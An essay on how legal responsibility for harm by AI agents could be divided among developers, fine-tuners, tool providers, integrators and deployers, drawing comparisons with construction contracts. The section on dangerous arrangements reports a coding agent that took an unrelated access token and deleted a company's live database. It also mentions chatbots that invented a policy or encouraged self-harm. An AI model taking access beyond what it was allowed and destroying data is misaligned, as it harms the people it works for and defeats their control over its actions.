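# Single or divided responsibility for AI agents: the evidence from construction

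## Who makes an AI agent, and who makes a building

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Someone sets the goal, and the agent decides which steps to take, such as searching databases, filling in forms, placing orders or sending payments. Most agents are the work of several firms, which make up the AI supply chain. One firm trains the underlying model, another may train it further for a narrower purpose, others run the databases and services that the agent calls, and somebody has to join these parts together and put the result to use. When an agent injures someone, it can be hard to tell which of these firms should be responsible.

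The building industry has had this difficulty for far longer. An architect, a general contractor and many specialist trades work on a single school, and if the roof leaks years later, the owner has to find out whose mistake it was. Owners and builders have tried several arrangements, from a contract that makes one firm responsible to a joint agreement in which everyone shares the losses.

### A prescription at twice the dose

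In an invented case, a clinic uses an agent to renew repeat prescriptions. A patient who takes a 25-milligram blood-pressure tablet twice a day asks for a renewal. The agent sends her pharmacy an order for 50-milligram tablets, still twice a day. After two weeks on double the dose, she faints on the stairs and breaks a hip. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $200,000.

The agent queried a drug database for her current dose, and the database returned 50 milligrams, the correct total for the day. The model misread this as the strength of one tablet. No single part of the agent had broken down. Five parties had a chance to prevent the error.

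| Role | What the party does | Its part in the doubled dose |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the general-purpose language model | Its model passed on a doubled dose without querying it |
| Fine-tuner | Trains that model further on pharmacy records | Its records gave doses per tablet, so the model learned to read every figure that way |
| Tool provider | Runs the drug database, which holds current prescriptions | Its database gives daily totals, a point it mentions only in the technical manual |
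| Integrator | Chooses the model and the database, connects them and sells the clinic a working agent | It never tested whether the two parts used the same convention |
| Deployer (the clinic) | Uses the agent with its own patients | It had stopped asking a doctor to look at renewals before they went out |

Agents already do this work. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) recounts that since January 2026 people in Utah have been able to renew about 190 medicines, for $4 each, through an AI service from the company Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle, and the system reads the drug and dose from it. The system then queries Surescripts, an outside source of prescription records, and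 passes the request to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. That check works only if the system reads the outside record correctly, which the invented clinic's agent failed to do.

The Utah service is still small. Company data cited by Nonalgorithmic show 2,317 refill requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Vaidya (2026) reported in October, in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, that the state had nonetheless approved three more pilots.

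### What each firm knows

Doctronic both supplies the Utah agent and runs the service, so it is integrator and deployer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after dropping those that barely appear. Many of them also hold several positions. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the big model developers, which the team used as starting points, so the true network is larger.

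*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models, training them further on their own legal data, and now sell the results as assistants for attorneys. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a fine-tuner can do this without knowing how the developer built the model, and that the developer need not know what the fine-tuner wants it for.

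The word "deployer" has two meanings in this literature. In the EU's AI Act, it means the organisation that uses the system, such as the clinic. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the firms in the middle that adapt the model, and calls the clinic the "user".

Their account of who knows what closely fits the prescription case. The developer knows its model's limits and typical failures but not how anyone will use it. The firms in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they tailor the model to the setting where the harm happens. The clinic understands its patients but may not know about weaknesses that others found further up the chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the clinic may never learn of a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not know it has created the risk, or the risk may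 come from the combination of parts and appear only in use. The doubled dose came from such a combination, since the database and the fine-tuned model were each internally consistent.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is part of a particular agent with particular tools. It adds that some other risks, such as the output of prohibited content, are easier to deal with in the model than in every agent that uses it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes the danger that a flaw in a developer's model update can reach many products at once.

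### Preventing, explaining, paying

People who ask who is responsible for the patient's fall may want to know who had a duty to prevent it, who has a duty to explain it, or who has a duty to pay for it. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) make a similar distinction in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, which sorts responses to harm in AI supply chains into the four categories in its title.

The Utah agreement covers all three duties, but not equally well. For prevention, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before anything goes to a pharmacy, check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then sample 5 to 10% a month. For explanation, Doctronic must log every decision point and send the state monthly reports, including how often its doctors agreed with the AI. But the state also excuses the company from the usual telehealth duty to keep each patient's medical record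 and make it available to her, so the regulator is likely to get a fuller explanation than the patient.

It is less clear who would pay for an injury. The agreement lets injured people seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, and the company carries malpractice insurance. But its terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Nonalgorithmic, drawing on an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, adds that the terms cap damages and require each patient to arbitrate individually.

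That article contrasts this with an ordinary renewal, where a physician who makes an error is a named clinician with a licence, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. An automated renewal involves the developer, a contracted physician who looked at an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who clicked through the terms. If each of them can blame another and none has to answer for an error, there is an accountability gap.

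The duties can fall on different parties. In the invented case, the clinic was well placed to prevent the harm by keeping a doctor in the loop, but only someone who knew the database's conventions could explain the harm. A duty can also fall on people who had no part in the software. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that under ordinary American malpractice law, clinicians may have to ask patients whether they have been taking prescribing advice from a chatbot.

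### Rules for dividing the bill

Suppose a court finds all five parties at fault and puts 40% of the blame on the integrator, 20% each on the fine-tuner and the tool provider, and 10% each on the developer and the clinic. How much the patient collects then depends on the liability rule.

Under joint and several liability, she can recover the whole $200,000 from any one of them. She would probably collect from whoever has the most money or the best insurance. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so the integrator owes her $80,000 and the fine-tuner $40,000. If the fine-tuner has gone bankrupt, she does not recover that $40,000.

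Recourse is a paying party's right to recover money from the others who contributed to the loss. An integrator that paid the patient in full could pursue the other four for $120,000. With the fine-tuner bankrupt, it could hope to recover $80,000. Either the integrator alone or the solvent parties together would bear the missing $40,000, instead of the patient.

A non-delegable duty is one that a party still answers for after hiring someone else to perform it. If the law treats safe prescribing as the clinic's non-delegable duty, the clinic cannot defend itself by showing that it bought the agent from a reputable integrator.

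Indemnity is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover another party's loss, and it protects that party only if the firm making the promise can pay. The integrator might have promised the clinic to cover any claim that a patient brings. The patient could still sue the clinic, which would then seek the money from the integrator. Doctronic made Utah this kind of promise when it agreed to hold the policy office and the state's licensing division harmless from claims arising out of the pilot.

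### The question and three positions

There are three views on whether the integrator should answer for the whole agent. Under integrated responsibility, the integrator answers to the clinic and the patient no matter who made the faulty part, then seeks to recover its losses from the other firms. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leans this way, treating the software that coordinates the model and the tools as the focal point for responsibility. Under fragmented responsibility, each party answers only for what it controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would place liability on whoever controls the layer that failed, and holds that recording a downstream firm as the system's owner does not make it responsible for layers beyond its control. Under the third view, all the firms answer together, either because the law lets the patient collect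 from any of them or because they have agreed to share losses.

### How an owner buys a building

Construction is a suitable test of these positions because it also has many firms working on one product, with faults that often surface late. Builders use the term "latent defect" for a fault that appears only after a building is handed over and in use. Building owners have used single, split and shared contracts side by side for decades, often for similar buildings, and have left records of what followed. Manufacturing offers little such variety, because the maker of a finished product normally answers for all of it, including the parts. It might still look like the closer match, and Reed and colleagues pass on a comparison between AI supply chains and those of manufacturers. Buildings and software differ in ways that may matter a good deal, so the comparison between them also needs testing.

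A building project's delivery model is the set of contracts that decides who designs, who builds and who answers to the owner. *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance* (Molenaar and Franz, 2018) distinguishes the common American models mainly by how many contracts the owner signs and when the builder joins.

In design-bid-build, the traditional model, the owner hires a designer, waits until the design is nearly complete, and then hires a general contractor, usually through competitive bidding on price. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *36.102 Definitions* (2026) describes two separate contracts, one for design and one for construction. The designer monitors the builder on the owner's behalf. Specialist trades, such as roofers and electricians, contract with the general contractor, not the owner. If the roof leaks, the owner can sue the designer for a bad drawing or the contractor for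 bad work, but has to establish which caused the leak while each blames the other.

Construction management at risk keeps the two contracts but brings the builder in when the design is between 20% and 60% complete. The owner picks the builder on qualifications, plan and fee because there is no finished design to price yet. The builder then advises on cost and on whether the drawings are practical to build, and often guarantees a maximum price, which is the "risk" in the name. The federal variant in *48 C.F.R. § 536.102* (2024) follows the same pattern. The owner still has two possible defendants, but their responsibilities are harder to separate because a builder who reviewed the drawings has taken some part in the design.

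In design-build, the owner signs one contract, either with a firm that both designs and builds or with a designer and a contractor who have teamed up. The design is then at most about 20% complete. If the roof leaks, the owner sues the design-builder, whatever the cause, and the design-builder must then pursue its own architect or roofer. The drawback for the owner is that the designer now works for the builder and no longer checks the builder's work on the owner's behalf. Many owners accept this, and design-build's share of American non-residential construction rose from an estimated 24% in 1996 to 38% in 2014.

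Despite its name, integrated project delivery shares responsibility among several parties. The owner, the architect, the contractor and sometimes the trades sign one agreement, manage the job jointly and share the project's gains and losses. Definitions vary. The American Institute of Architects' *Integrated Project Delivery* (2007) says the principles can be applied under a variety of contracts, while the law firm Hanson Bridgett reserves the term for projects with early involvement, joint management and shared risk. The agreement for the Sutter Health Eden Medical Center, a hospital project in California, had 11 parties, according to AIA Contract Documents' *The IPD Incentive* (2022). The method also relies on liability waivers among the main participants, as ENR's *Integrated Project Delivery Boosters Ignore Many Flashing Red Lights* notes. As far as those waivers reach, an owner whose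 roof leaks cannot sue any of them, and bears the cost of the repair under whatever sharing formula the parties agreed.

In the prescription case, the clinic is the owner. It bought a finished agent from an integrator, which is close to a design-build contract. If it had licensed the model and the database itself and hired a programmer to connect them, the arrangement would have been closer to design-bid-build, and the clinic would have taken on part of the integrator's job. The patient is like a pupil under the leaking roof, who signed none of the building contracts and whose claim depends on the liability rules rather than the delivery model. The comparison is less exact in Utah, where the patient does sign the company's terms of service.

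## The case for one responsible integrator

The argument for a single responsible party starts from the position of the injured person. The patient who fell on the stairs knows that she took the wrong dose and that her clinic's software ordered it. If each firm answers only for its own part, she has to find out that a database reported daily totals and that someone had trained the model on per-tablet figures before she can tell whom to sue.

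### One party to sue

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, gives the fullest version of the argument. In one example, a man who has lost both arms drives an adapted car using AI-controlled prostheses. The car leaves the road and he dies. He may have steered badly, the prostheses may have misread his nerve signals, or a maintenance firm may have done poor work. Some of these causes can occur together and others rule each other out. Establishing which of them caused his death would be slow and expensive.

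Joint and several liability is only a partial remedy. It lets a claimant collect everything from any one firm at fault, but she must still show that the firm was at fault, and a maintenance firm that did its job properly owes nothing. A cautious claimant would therefore sue every firm involved. The law could instead make every firm liable simply for having taken part, but Bertolini objects that each would then have to insure against the whole loss, so several firms would buy cover for the same accident.

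Bertolini proposes that one "operator" should pay for the harm a system causes, whether or not anyone was careless. The operator's only firm defence would be force majeure, an outside event beyond anyone's control, though Bertolini is open to a second defence where the victim was totally reckless. The claimant would have to show that the system harmed her, but not whose part failed. The rule would cover only the systems that EU law classes as high-risk. It remains a proposal. The European Commission has withdrawn the draft directive that Bertolini wanted to rewrite around this rule, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

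### Who chose the combination

Any firm in the chain could in principle be the single responsible party, but the case for the integrator is that it chose the parts. In the prescription case, the model developer had no dealings with the database, and the tool provider had none with the model. The integrator could have tested the finished agent with a known prescription, 25 milligrams twice a day, and checked the resulting order. The clinic could have run the same test, but it had paid for a working agent.

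People who build agents describe similar faults. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, seven of whom described errors that accumulate as work passes between models, tools and other agents. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) summarises work by Cemri and colleagues, who sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, some of which arise between agents rather than within one. Neither source gives the share of harmful failures that come from combining components, so the evidence supports saying that many do, but not that most do.

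Other interviews suggest that engineers rarely take responsibility for a whole system unless someone assigns it to them. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers at companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Many thought that the questions responsible-AI guidelines ask about potential harms were outside their power or their role. One engineer, who had assembled translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and placed "final responsibility" on the client who deployed the service. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels.

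In *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, Widder (2023) blames modularity, the practice of building software from standard parts so that nobody has to understand all of it. Modularity also leaves nobody with all the knowledge needed to feel responsible for the result.

Widder and Nafus did their interviews before today's agents existed. Later research, though limited, points the same way. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that only a small but growing number dealt with supply chains. Of the 35 IBM developers, 15 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside their own role. Eight raised the problem of unclear accountability for what an agent does. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a vulnerability that was "not a priority"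 for the team responsible for the tool, so the developer's team had to find workarounds.

All of these developers worked for the same company. Making one firm legally responsible therefore does not ensure that anyone inside it oversees the whole agent, but it does stop the firm from using its internal confusion as a defence against an injured customer.

### Pricing the risk and passing it on

Bertolini argues that a firm that is certain of its liability can estimate the cost, insure against it and spread the premium across its customers. Suppose the integrator serves 400 clinics, each of which renews 5,000 prescriptions a year, and that one renewal in 200,000 causes an injury costing $200,000. The integrator should expect ten such injuries a year, costing $2 million in total, which it could cover by adding $1 to the price of each renewal. A single clinic would expect one injury every 40 years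 and would have little idea what to set aside. The integrator may not be able to pass on the whole dollar, because clinics that can easily do without the service will refuse to pay more.

The integrator is also better placed to recover money from its suppliers. If the tool provider was 20% to blame for the patient's injury, its share is $40,000, which might not justify the cost of a lawsuit. If the same fault caused all ten injuries, the integrator could combine them into one claim for $400,000. Unlike the patient, the integrator also negotiates with the database company before anyone gets hurt, and it can ask for an indemnity, a clear statement of how the database reports doses, and notice of any change.

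*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that as software gets better at connecting tools, customers will pay less for assembly but may keep paying for a supplier that is accountable for results in their field.

### The same promise in construction

Sellers of design-build make much the same case to building owners. AGC, the American general contractors' association, includes a "single point of responsibility for both the design and construction" in its definition of the method. The Design-Build Institute of America, which promotes the method, calls this "the design-build distinction" in its *Owners FAQ* and promises "fewer claims and less litigation". It cites a study to support its claims about cost and speed but gives no figures on litigation.

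The legal argument for design-build is stronger than the sales pitch. Performance Services' *What is Design Build* (2022), a primer on a contractor's website, explains that when design and construction are contracted separately, the architect promises to meet a professional standard of care but does not warrant that the drawings are free of error. Under the Spearin doctrine, an American rule, an owner who gives drawings to a builder implicitly promises that they are adequate. If the drawings contain a mistake that a careful architect could have made, the builder can charge the owner for the extra work, and the owner cannot recover the money from the architect. Design-build largely closes this gap because the same firm supplies the drawings and builds from them.

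A clinic that assembled its own agent could face a similar gap. The programmer it hired could say that the connection worked as ordered, and the database company could point to its manual. Buying a finished agent from an integrator avoids this, but the clinic gives up independent checking, as an owner does under design-build.

### When the agent picks its own parts

The integrator is harder to identify when the agent chooses its own helpers. An orchestrating agent splits a request into subtasks and hands them to specialist agents, which other companies may have built. In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, Anita Srinivasan asks who should be liable if harm comes from the way these agents interact. The usual product-liability rules for component parts assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. Here the orchestrator selects them during the job,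 and its developer may never have heard of the companies that built them. California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy but does not settle which of several companies should pay.

Srinivasan suggests three options for assigning liability, one of which is "a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility". Under this presumption, a court would treat that developer as mainly responsible unless the developer proved otherwise. The other two options are joint and several liability and proportional fault, and Srinivasan does not choose among the three. Srinivasan puts more weight on requiring companies to log every handoff between agents and give each agent a verifiable identity, since a court has no basis for dividing the blame without such records.

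The presumption would help an injured person less than Bertolini's rule, because a developer with good logs might show that another company's agent caused the harm, and the claimant would then have to pursue that company. But the firm that designed the orchestrator would have to explain the accident, and a developer that had kept no logs would find it hard to rebut the presumption.

### Integrator or deployer

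Under Bertolini's rule, the clinic would probably be responsible in the prescription case, not the integrator. The clinic is the "operator", the last party to deal with the victim while using the system to provide a product or service. A person injured by a company's product while using it would claim against that company. If a professional organisation was using the system, she would claim against the organisation. Either way, she could easily tell whom to sue.

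Courts have held deployers responsible for what their chatbots tell people. Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?*, a blog post, describes a Canadian tribunal's order that Air Canada pay a passenger CAD 812.02 after the airline's chatbot invented a policy on bereavement fares. In May 2026 a German appeal court held a clinic responsible for a chatbot that had made up professional credentials for its directors. Neither case involved a physical injury, but both show that a claimant needs to know little about the supply chain when the deployer is held responsible.

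Patients can conveniently claim against the clinic, but the clinic is poorly placed to bear the final cost. It did not choose the parts, may know little about their weaknesses, and sees too few injuries to notice a pattern, whereas the integrator sees failures across all its customers. The patient can therefore claim against the clinic, while a single contract requires the integrator to reimburse the clinic, much like an owner's contract with a design-builder. Bertolini would prefer to go further and make both the provider and the deployer liable to injured people. Which of them pays would depend on the circumstances of the injury. That question does not arise when one company fills both roles, as Doctronic does in Utah.

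### Small integrators and powerful suppliers

The plan to pass costs upstream depends on the integrator being able to bargain with its suppliers. A start-up selling software to clinics may have to accept whatever terms a large model developer offers, including a refusal to accept liability. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a few well-resourced organisations dominate the most advanced models, and that switching an application to another model can be costly. The integrator might then have to pay for the developer's mistakes as well as its own.

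Bertolini answers that legislation should expressly grant the right of recourse, so that the integrator would not have to negotiate for it. That would help only if the law also prevented suppliers from making integrators waive the right in their contracts. A better reply is that if the integrator were not liable to the patient, she would face the same developer with less money and less information than the integrator has. But the integrator's liability does not help her if the integrator goes bankrupt, a risk that construction owners know well.

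### Faults the integrator could not see

It may also seem unfair to make an integrator pay for a flaw in a model that it did not train and cannot inspect. Deng and colleagues note that firms building applications may have little insight into the design decisions behind the models they use. *Law at the Speed of AI* would not hold these firms responsible for parts they do not control.

Bertolini replies that strict liability makes the party that profits from a system bear the costs of running it, without implying blame. European consumer law already treats shops this way, holding the seller liable to the buyer for goods that do not conform to the contract, whatever the cause. An integrator that cannot inspect a model can still test the finished agent, choose another supplier, buy insurance or decide not to sell, none of which the patient could do.

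This is a good argument about who should pay for harm, but a weaker one about who should prevent it. Bertolini doubts that liability rules do much to make products safer, and relies instead on safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputations. It would also be hard to justify fining an integrator, or taking away its licence, over a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulators, would keep the organisation that uses the AI as the "primary responsible actor" but also recognise where developers and integrators shape the risk. In the prescription case, the clinic would answer to its regulator first, but the regulator could also ask why the database company had mentioned its daily totals only in the technical manual.

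## The case for each party answering for what it controls

Supporters of fragmented responsibility think a firm should answer for a harm only as far as it could have known about the risk and done something about it. They would apply this test to every firm in the chain, so an integrator would not have to answer for a flaw that it could neither see nor change.

### Knowledge and control together

A firm that knows about a danger but can't control it can only warn others, and a firm that can control it won't act if it doesn't know anything is wrong. According to Reed and colleagues, Fraser and Suzor (2025) therefore argue in *Locating fault for AI harms* that one party needs both knowledge and control at the same time. In the prescription case, the database company knew that its figures were daily totals but did not decide how the agent used them. The integrator decided that, but had not noticed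 that the figures were daily totals.

Reed and colleagues find the same split between developers, who know how a model fails, and users, who know what it is for. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer must document known biases in its training data, but it probably cannot predict how the risk will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on one party is unfair, because that party would be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control, and ineffective, because it would lack the means to carry out its duty.

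Even so, they would have the user answer to its regulator first. A clinic cannot control every step an agent takes, but it decides whether to use the agent and whether a doctor looks at the results. After its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority tried to escape this kind of responsibility by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument, because the tax authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its output.

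Reed and colleagues therefore support only part of the fragmented position. They would add duties for developers and integrators, based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the user's duties. They also discuss what regulators should demand, which does not settle who should compensate an injured patient. Microsoft funded the research, although regulating AI suppliers more closely would not obviously benefit the company.

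### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see along its own supply chain. A firm usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but it may know nothing beyond that. The clinic knows its integrator and may know which model the agent runs on, but it has probably never heard of the fine-tuner. The developer knows the fine-tuner as a customer but does not know that the clinic exists.

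The chain can also change from one use to the next. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a video service that detects a face triggers a second company's service to identify the person and then a third system to record the sighting. If no face appears, the other two are not involved. The full list of participants may become clear only afterwards. One cloud company can also appear at several points in the same chain, so a customer with three suppliers may depend on one firm behind all three.

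Risk assessment is difficult when one firm builds a model and another uses it, because a proper assessment needs to cover both the building and the use. Cobbe and colleagues think that often nobody knows enough about both. They warn that if the law makes the firm using a model vouch for its training, that firm cannot do so honestly and may just pretend. They were criticising a draft of the AI Act, and the final version also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

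EU data protection law already divides responsibility roughly this way. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the EU's Court of Justice has held several organisations responsible for a single chain of data processing, though typically only for the stages each one influences. An organisation also cannot escape its duties by using somebody else's platform.

The same example shows a weakness. AI providers often describe themselves in their contracts as "processors", who act on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties, even when they determine how the service works. The Court looks at the facts rather than the label, but someone first has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

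### Layers, and the joins between them

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper, divides an agent into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and applies the control test to them. It proposes a public register showing which firm holds each layer, so that firms could be held liable for what they control.

Registering as the owner of the whole agent would not make a downstream firm responsible for every layer. If it did, a developer could shed responsibility for its model by having every customer sign as the owner of the finished product, while still deciding when to update the model, what to change and when to withdraw it.

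The layer test works less well when nothing inside a layer has failed, as in the prescription case. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the general point that each firm can control only the components it manages, while some risks arise from how components interact. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) add in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that development, deployment and use are not cleanly separate stages.

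The natural fix is to treat the connections as a separate layer, which the integrator controls. The integrator would then answer for much of the patient's injury even under fragmented responsibility, because it connected the two parts and never tested the connection. The two positions give similar results for faults of combination. They differ most when the fault lies inside the model or the database, where single responsibility would make the integrator pay and a control test would make the supplier of the faulty part pay.

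Control can also move without any change in the contracts. *Redrawing the AI Map* describes specialist firms whose customers begin to review and approve work inside another company's orchestrator. The specialist may remain liable under its contract while the other company decides when to use the specialist's product and keeps the comments, approvals and logs. A register of who owns each layer would not show this change unless someone kept it up to date.

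### Dangerous arrangements

Looking for the part that failed may be a mistake. Fraser points out in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* that an AI system's output depends on its training data, settings, connected services and users all at once, so nobody can work backwards from an accident to a single technical cause. Fraser and Suzor borrow from safety engineering the idea that the hazard is the set of conditions that made the accident likely, including what the system lets people do, where they use it and how the organisations around it work. People control many of these conditions and can often foresee the danger, even if they could not have predicted the particular output.

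Fraser's example is the companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner. Some users became emotionally dependent on them, and several harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it. No engineer could have predicted the exact messages, but in more than one case the companies had marketed the chatbots to people with mental health problems, made them available to children, and offered cruel or possessive personas. A court can judge those decisions without knowing why the model produced a particular sentence.

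A recent accident with a coding agent can be analysed in the same way. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that in April a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. When the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, it took an access token from a file that had nothing to do with its task. The token worked with PocketOS's cloud provider, and the agent deleted the storage volume where the company kept its live database.

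Four firms had some control over what happened. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built an agent that could carry out the deletion without asking anyone, the cloud provider accepted the token, and PocketOS had a working token in a file that the agent could read. Each could have changed its own part without knowing why the model deleted the volume. Whether any of them was careless is a separate question, which a court could consider for each firm.

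This approach also deals with the likely defence that nobody could have foreseen the exact failure. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe it narrowly. The patient would say that an agent sending prescriptions might obviously send the wrong dose. The integrator would say that nobody could have expected the model to mistake a daily total for the strength of a tablet. Abungu argues that excusing a developer because the exact chain of events was new puts responsibility in the wrong place. This seems right, because precautions against a wrong dose, such as an alert whenever a dose changes, are much the same whatever causes the error.

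### Developers at the top of the chain

The control test does not necessarily spare model developers, although they are the furthest from the patient, because they choose the training data, the length of training and the safeguards. An article in Lawfare argues that the developer of an agent or system is generally best placed to reduce its risks, and can spread the cost through its prices. An integrator that buys its model makes few of these choices, so the argument applies most strongly to the company that trained the model.

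Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a qualified defence of applying negligence law to the companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which Bertolini would impose on operators, liability does not depend on care. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses, and because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

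Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend negligence law in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty of care for economic and emotional injuries, as well as physical ones, when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Second, courts would adopt a malfunction doctrine based on product-liability law. If a model did something close to a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

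The malfunction doctrine would help the owner of a deleted database more than the patient, because deleting a company's live data without permission looks like wrongdoing. Misreading an ambiguous number looks like an ordinary mistake, and the developer could blame the fine-tuner for it.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would go further on knowledge. They compare training a model to doing research, and would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its training data reflects. If that data included warnings about confusing daily totals with tablet strengths, the developer could not claim it was unaware of the risk. But a general-purpose model's training data covers almost everything, so its developer would count as knowing about nearly every risk in medicine, law and engineering, and the knowledge half of the test would no longer limit its liability.

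For now, these are arguments about what the law should become. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. The gaps matter more in the United States because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

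### Five firms to sue

The main objection to dividing responsibility, and the basis of the case for a single integrator, is that each firm can blame another and leave the patient, who has the least time of anyone, to sort it out. Courts have spent decades dividing the blame between designers and builders in building cases.

In a variation on the example, the patient again loses $200,000 and the shares of blame are the same, but proving a case against any one firm costs her $30,000 in lawyers and experts, which she cannot recover. She would lose money by suing the developer or the clinic, since each owes her only $20,000. She would sue the other three, collect $160,000, spend $90,000 and keep $70,000. If one party answered for everything, she would bring one claim and keep $170,000.

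The control test can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that if a company's liability depends on how much control it exercises over its agent, it can reduce its liability by exercising less. The same problem arises when liability depends on what a company knew. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that barely monitors its AI can plausibly say it did not know about a fault, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, and concludes that society also urgently needs regulation that applies before models are released.

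Kolt proposes that each firm's liability depend on its ability to prevent the harm and its resources to put things right afterwards. Firms would no longer benefit from looking away, but the patient would have to prove what a firm could have known and done as well as what it did.

### Duties to log, disclose and cooperate

Supporters of divided responsibility reply that the law can make the firms work out what went wrong. If each had to keep records, tell its customers about known weaknesses and open its files after an accident, the patient would not have to do this herself. Wu takes this approach in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, which keeps liability based on fault but adds transparency duties and rules on disclosing evidence to lighten the victim's burden.

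Some of these duties exist already, mostly for the benefit of customers and regulators.

| Duty | Already law or in force by contract | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers about the model | In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must inform firms that adapt them | Reed and colleagues want much more exchange of information, and want it to be compulsory |
| Keep logs | Utah's agreement with Doctronic; the AI Act's duty on users of high-risk systems, now postponed | Srinivasan wants a record of every handoff between agents; *Law at the Speed of AI* wants a public register |
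| Cooperate with regulators | British financial firms must secure their outsourcing suppliers' cooperation | Reed and colleagues want reviewers to see logs in real time |
| Give evidence to the injured person | The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Wu wants disclosure rules as part of fault-based liability |

The British rules show how a regulator can influence suppliers through their customers. A financial firm that outsources work must make sure that the supplier discloses anything likely to have a material effect on its service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that cloud companies and other suppliers responded by offering special contract terms to financial customers. Since 2025 the Treasury has also been able to bring a supplier under direct supervision by designating it a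 "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to join the list by the end of 2026. The sources on AI agents describe no comparable arrangement for clinics, and a small clinic has little power to negotiate one.

The European duties are weaker than they look. Developers give their customers generic information because they do not know how the customers will use the model. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including the duty to keep logs, and AIhub expects meaningful enforcement in 2027 or 2028. The Product Liability Directive does help injured people directly, since it lets a court order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, but the claimant must first find a defendant.

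Contracts alone will not fill the gaps. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to plead confidentiality, and a customer cannot ask for information it does not know it needs. The clinic would have had no reason to ask whether the database reported doses per day or per tablet.

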